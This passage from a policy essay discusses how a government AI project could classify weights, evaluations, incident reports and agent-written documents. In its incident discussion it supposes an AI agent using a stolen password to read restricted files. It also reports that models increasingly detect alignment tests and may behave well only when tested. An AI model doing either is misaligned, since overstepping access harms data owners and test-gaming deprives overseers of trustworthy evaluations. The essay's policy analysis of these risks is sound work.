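The scores also have limits as a safety measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they miss everything a model gains after pretraining, and that companies' figures are hard to compare because they divide up text differently. Alder would therefore have to publish its test conditions too. METR once published a graph of capability scores without most of the data behind it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with other trend lines and found that a single jump followed by a moderate acceleration fitted it quite well, but outsiders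 can't determine which trend is right without the data.

### Dangerous capabilities and safety failures

Rows 10 and 11 separate a warning from instructions. If an Alder model can help a novice make a biological weapon, hospitals, other developers and Congress need to know that such models exist, but they don't need the prompts that produced the help. Announcing the capability tells rivals it is possible, but most of them already expect it, so secrecy would protect little.

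The official has no authority to set a level for nuclear weapons data, which is Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. If the Defense Department ran Alder and the guide covered such data, she would have to coordinate it with the department's official for nuclear matters. The draft also has no row for flaws that a model finds in other people's software. The software's owners have to learn about those flaws to repair them, so someone must decide case by case whom to tell.

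The entry on safety failures is the hardest to write. Suppose an Alder agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, finds another agent's password and uses it to copy files it has no permission to read. There are good arguments for classifying everything about the episode. A foreign spy could use a report of the episode to find the password store or to steer Alder's agents, and a rival would learn which part of the project was in trouble. Staff might also report fewer failures if they expected them to appear in the press.

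On the other side, companies train similar agents in similar ways, so the next developer may have the same accident. dprkay links to a brief report that OpenAI published on a breach of its research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during security tests. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) called openness about risks, incidents and safeguards necessary but not sufficient for an informed public debate. Congress would also have to decide whether to keep paying for Alder, and some of the people a failure could harm have no part in the project.

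The ban on using secrecy to hide errors or avoid embarrassment wouldn't stop an official who also had a genuine security reason from withholding the whole report. Row 13 makes that harder because it marks what happened, why, and what harm resulted as Unclassified from the start. Only the details in rows 11, 12 and 14 can be secret. For example, Alder could say that an agent used a stolen password to read restricted files, but withhold the location of the password store until engineers had secured it.

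Other developers could object that the open version leaves out what they most need. Alder can give the details immediately to cleared staff at other American companies, but foreign developers and most academics would have to wait for the repair. Some failures may have no repair, for instance if a model behaves well only when it detects a test. A rule of "Secret until repaired" would keep these failures secret indefinitely. The one-year limit requires the official to decide again, and after a year without a repair, outside help may be worth more than secrecy.

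Methods for making models safer need similar care, because many of them also make models more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer who had stolen that technique before its publication could have made every later model more useful and better aligned with its users' wishes. If Alder had classified it as an insight, competitors would have fallen behind, and their models would also have been less safe. The official should therefore presume that a method is open if its main effect is to make models safer, and explain in writing whenever she classifies one.

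### Models that learn from secrets

A model can repeat passages from its training data, and no test can prove that it never will. Rows 3 and 4 therefore classify a model's weights at the level of the most sensitive data it has learned from. A single Top Secret document in the training data would make the whole model Top Secret, possibly for 25 years or more, well beyond its useful life.

Alder can limit this burden by training on unclassified data first. Engineers would save a copy of the resulting model, then train a second copy on the secret documents. Only the second copy would move to row 3 or 4, and engineers who don't need the government's secrets could keep working with the first.

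Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of the computing power. A distilled model can contain much of what made the original worth protecting, even though nobody has copied the original's weights.

Within Alder, a distilled model should start at the same classification level as its teacher. Some of these models will be too weak to need that level, or will have learned only arithmetic from a Top Secret teacher, and the official could lower them one at a time. She can't apply the same rule outside the project. If Alder published a million answers and a student in Seoul trained a model on them, the guide wouldn't bind him.

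A million of a model's answers could each be harmless but together let a rival copy much of the model. Classification by compilation would be hard to apply to them, since officials can't classify a collection just because it is large, and nobody knows exactly how many answers a rival would need. Limiting how many questions each user may ask would be simpler and wouldn't turn ordinary answers into secrets.

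Each output should be classified by its content. If a model trained on open data explains how rainbows form, the answer is Unclassified under row 15, even though the weights are Secret. If it works out a step towards a biological weapon, row 11 applies, whether or not it was given any secret information. An output from a model in row 3 or 4 should start at the model's level, because an innocent-looking sentence might come from a secret document. Someone must check the output before sending it to a less secure network. This resembles the rule for databases that can't determine the level of a search result.

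### When AI agents write the documents

In September 2026, OpenAI said its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR's *Notes* cite Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Agents would probably write most of Alder's code, test reports and internal messages.

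Suppose 200 Alder engineers used to produce five items each a day and now produce eight times as many. Checking the markings on all 8,000 items, at two minutes each, would take 267 hours a day, or 33 people working full time. The project can't rely on people to mark every item.

A better approach is to assign each agent to a folder for one annex before it starts work. Everything the agent wrote there would start at the folder's classification level. Marking software could then suggest lower levels for individual paragraphs, and people would check a random sample and everything about to leave the folder. Many harmless items would stay Secret because nobody asked for them, but this matters little if nobody needs them.

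Each document must still carry a person's name, because the order holds people responsible for derivative classification. The engineer who assigned the task is the obvious choice. But when she has read only one in fifty of the items that carry her name, it gives less assurance that they are marked correctly, so Alder should record which items a person checked.

Agents can also carry secrets between companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could show restricted information to someone with no right to see it. An agent that worked for Marlow in the morning should not keep its memory of that work when it helps Tansy in the afternoon. If Alder used records of the Marlow agent's work to train its next shared model, Tansy's engineers might also learn Marlow's method by asking the model for advice.

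### Five documents and two other guides

The drafters can test their 15 entries against two simpler guides. Under a narrow guide, weights and listed insights are Secret and everything else about Alder is Unclassified. Under a broad one, all technical information about Alder's models, training, tests, computing and failures is Secret for ten years. Suppose the official has listed Marlow's method after all, and that it works by changing the order of a model's training data.

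| Document | Narrow guide | Broad guide | The 15 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper with a graph of two training runs and their settings | Releases settings that may reveal Marlow's method | Makes the whole paper Secret | Withhold the settings, if the reviewer recognises them |
| Evaluation report on help with a biological task | Releases the prompts | Hides the warning too | Release the warning, withhold the prompts |
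| Incident report on the stolen password | Releases the location of the password store | Hides the failure | Release the failure, withhold the location until the repair |
| Job-talk slide: "We halved training costs by reordering the data" | Makes the slide Secret | Makes the slide Secret, along with the rest of the talk | Make the slide Secret |
| Congressional briefing on progress and problems | Releases an unrepaired security gap | Makes the whole briefing Secret | Split the briefing into open and closed parts |

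The paper's text never mentions Marlow's method, so a reviewer using the narrow guide would probably approve the paper. But the caption reveals the method by listing the settings for two sets of runs, one of which needs half as much computing power as the other. The broad guide would stop the leak, but it would also bar the paper's co-author, a professor without a clearance, from keeping her own draft. A reviewer using the 15 entries would reach the right answer only by knowing the method well enough to recognize it in a caption. The annex should list the settings that would reveal the method.

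None of the 15 entries covers test designs, but the evaluation report's appendix describes the imaginary laboratory that the testers built for the model. Girit, Hariharan and Shor found in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the surroundings look fake. A later model that had read the appendix might recognise the laboratory and behave differently. Calling test designs a national security secret would be excessive, and Alder could instead leave the appendix out when it publishes the report.

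For the incident report, the broad guide does the most harm. It would keep the failure from other developers for ten years, although engineers might change the password store within a day. The narrow guide would allow the location to be published too early, before the engineers had changed the store.

All three guides classify the slide correctly, but none can stop the engineer from showing it, because she made it at home for an interview and no reviewer will see it. She might also leave the slide out and answer a question with "look at the order of the data". The broad guide may make disclosure more likely, because an engineer who may not describe any of her work has to choose between breaking the rule and never changing jobs.

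The RAND report's stricter security levels include reviews of publications and social media, limits on foreign travel and, at the highest level, a ban on working on insights from home. The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, though most on both sides accepted that they would improve security and be very costly. For an insight worth four to eight months, a short talk with each departing engineer about exactly what she may not say is probably a better trade-off.

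The congressional briefing combines a test score, the computing power behind it, the password incident and a security gap that engineers haven't fixed. The narrow guide would let an official describe the gap at a televised hearing. Under the broad guide, members could hear everything in a closed room but tell voters almost nothing. The 15 entries put the score and the incident in the open part of the briefing, and the computing power and the security gap in the closed part.

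That split leaves Alder's managers to decide which sentences go in the closed part, and they may put an embarrassing one there. Committee staff could ask for the guide's row number beside every sentence in that part. If a manager cited row 14 for a cost overrun, the staff would see at once that the row didn't cover it.
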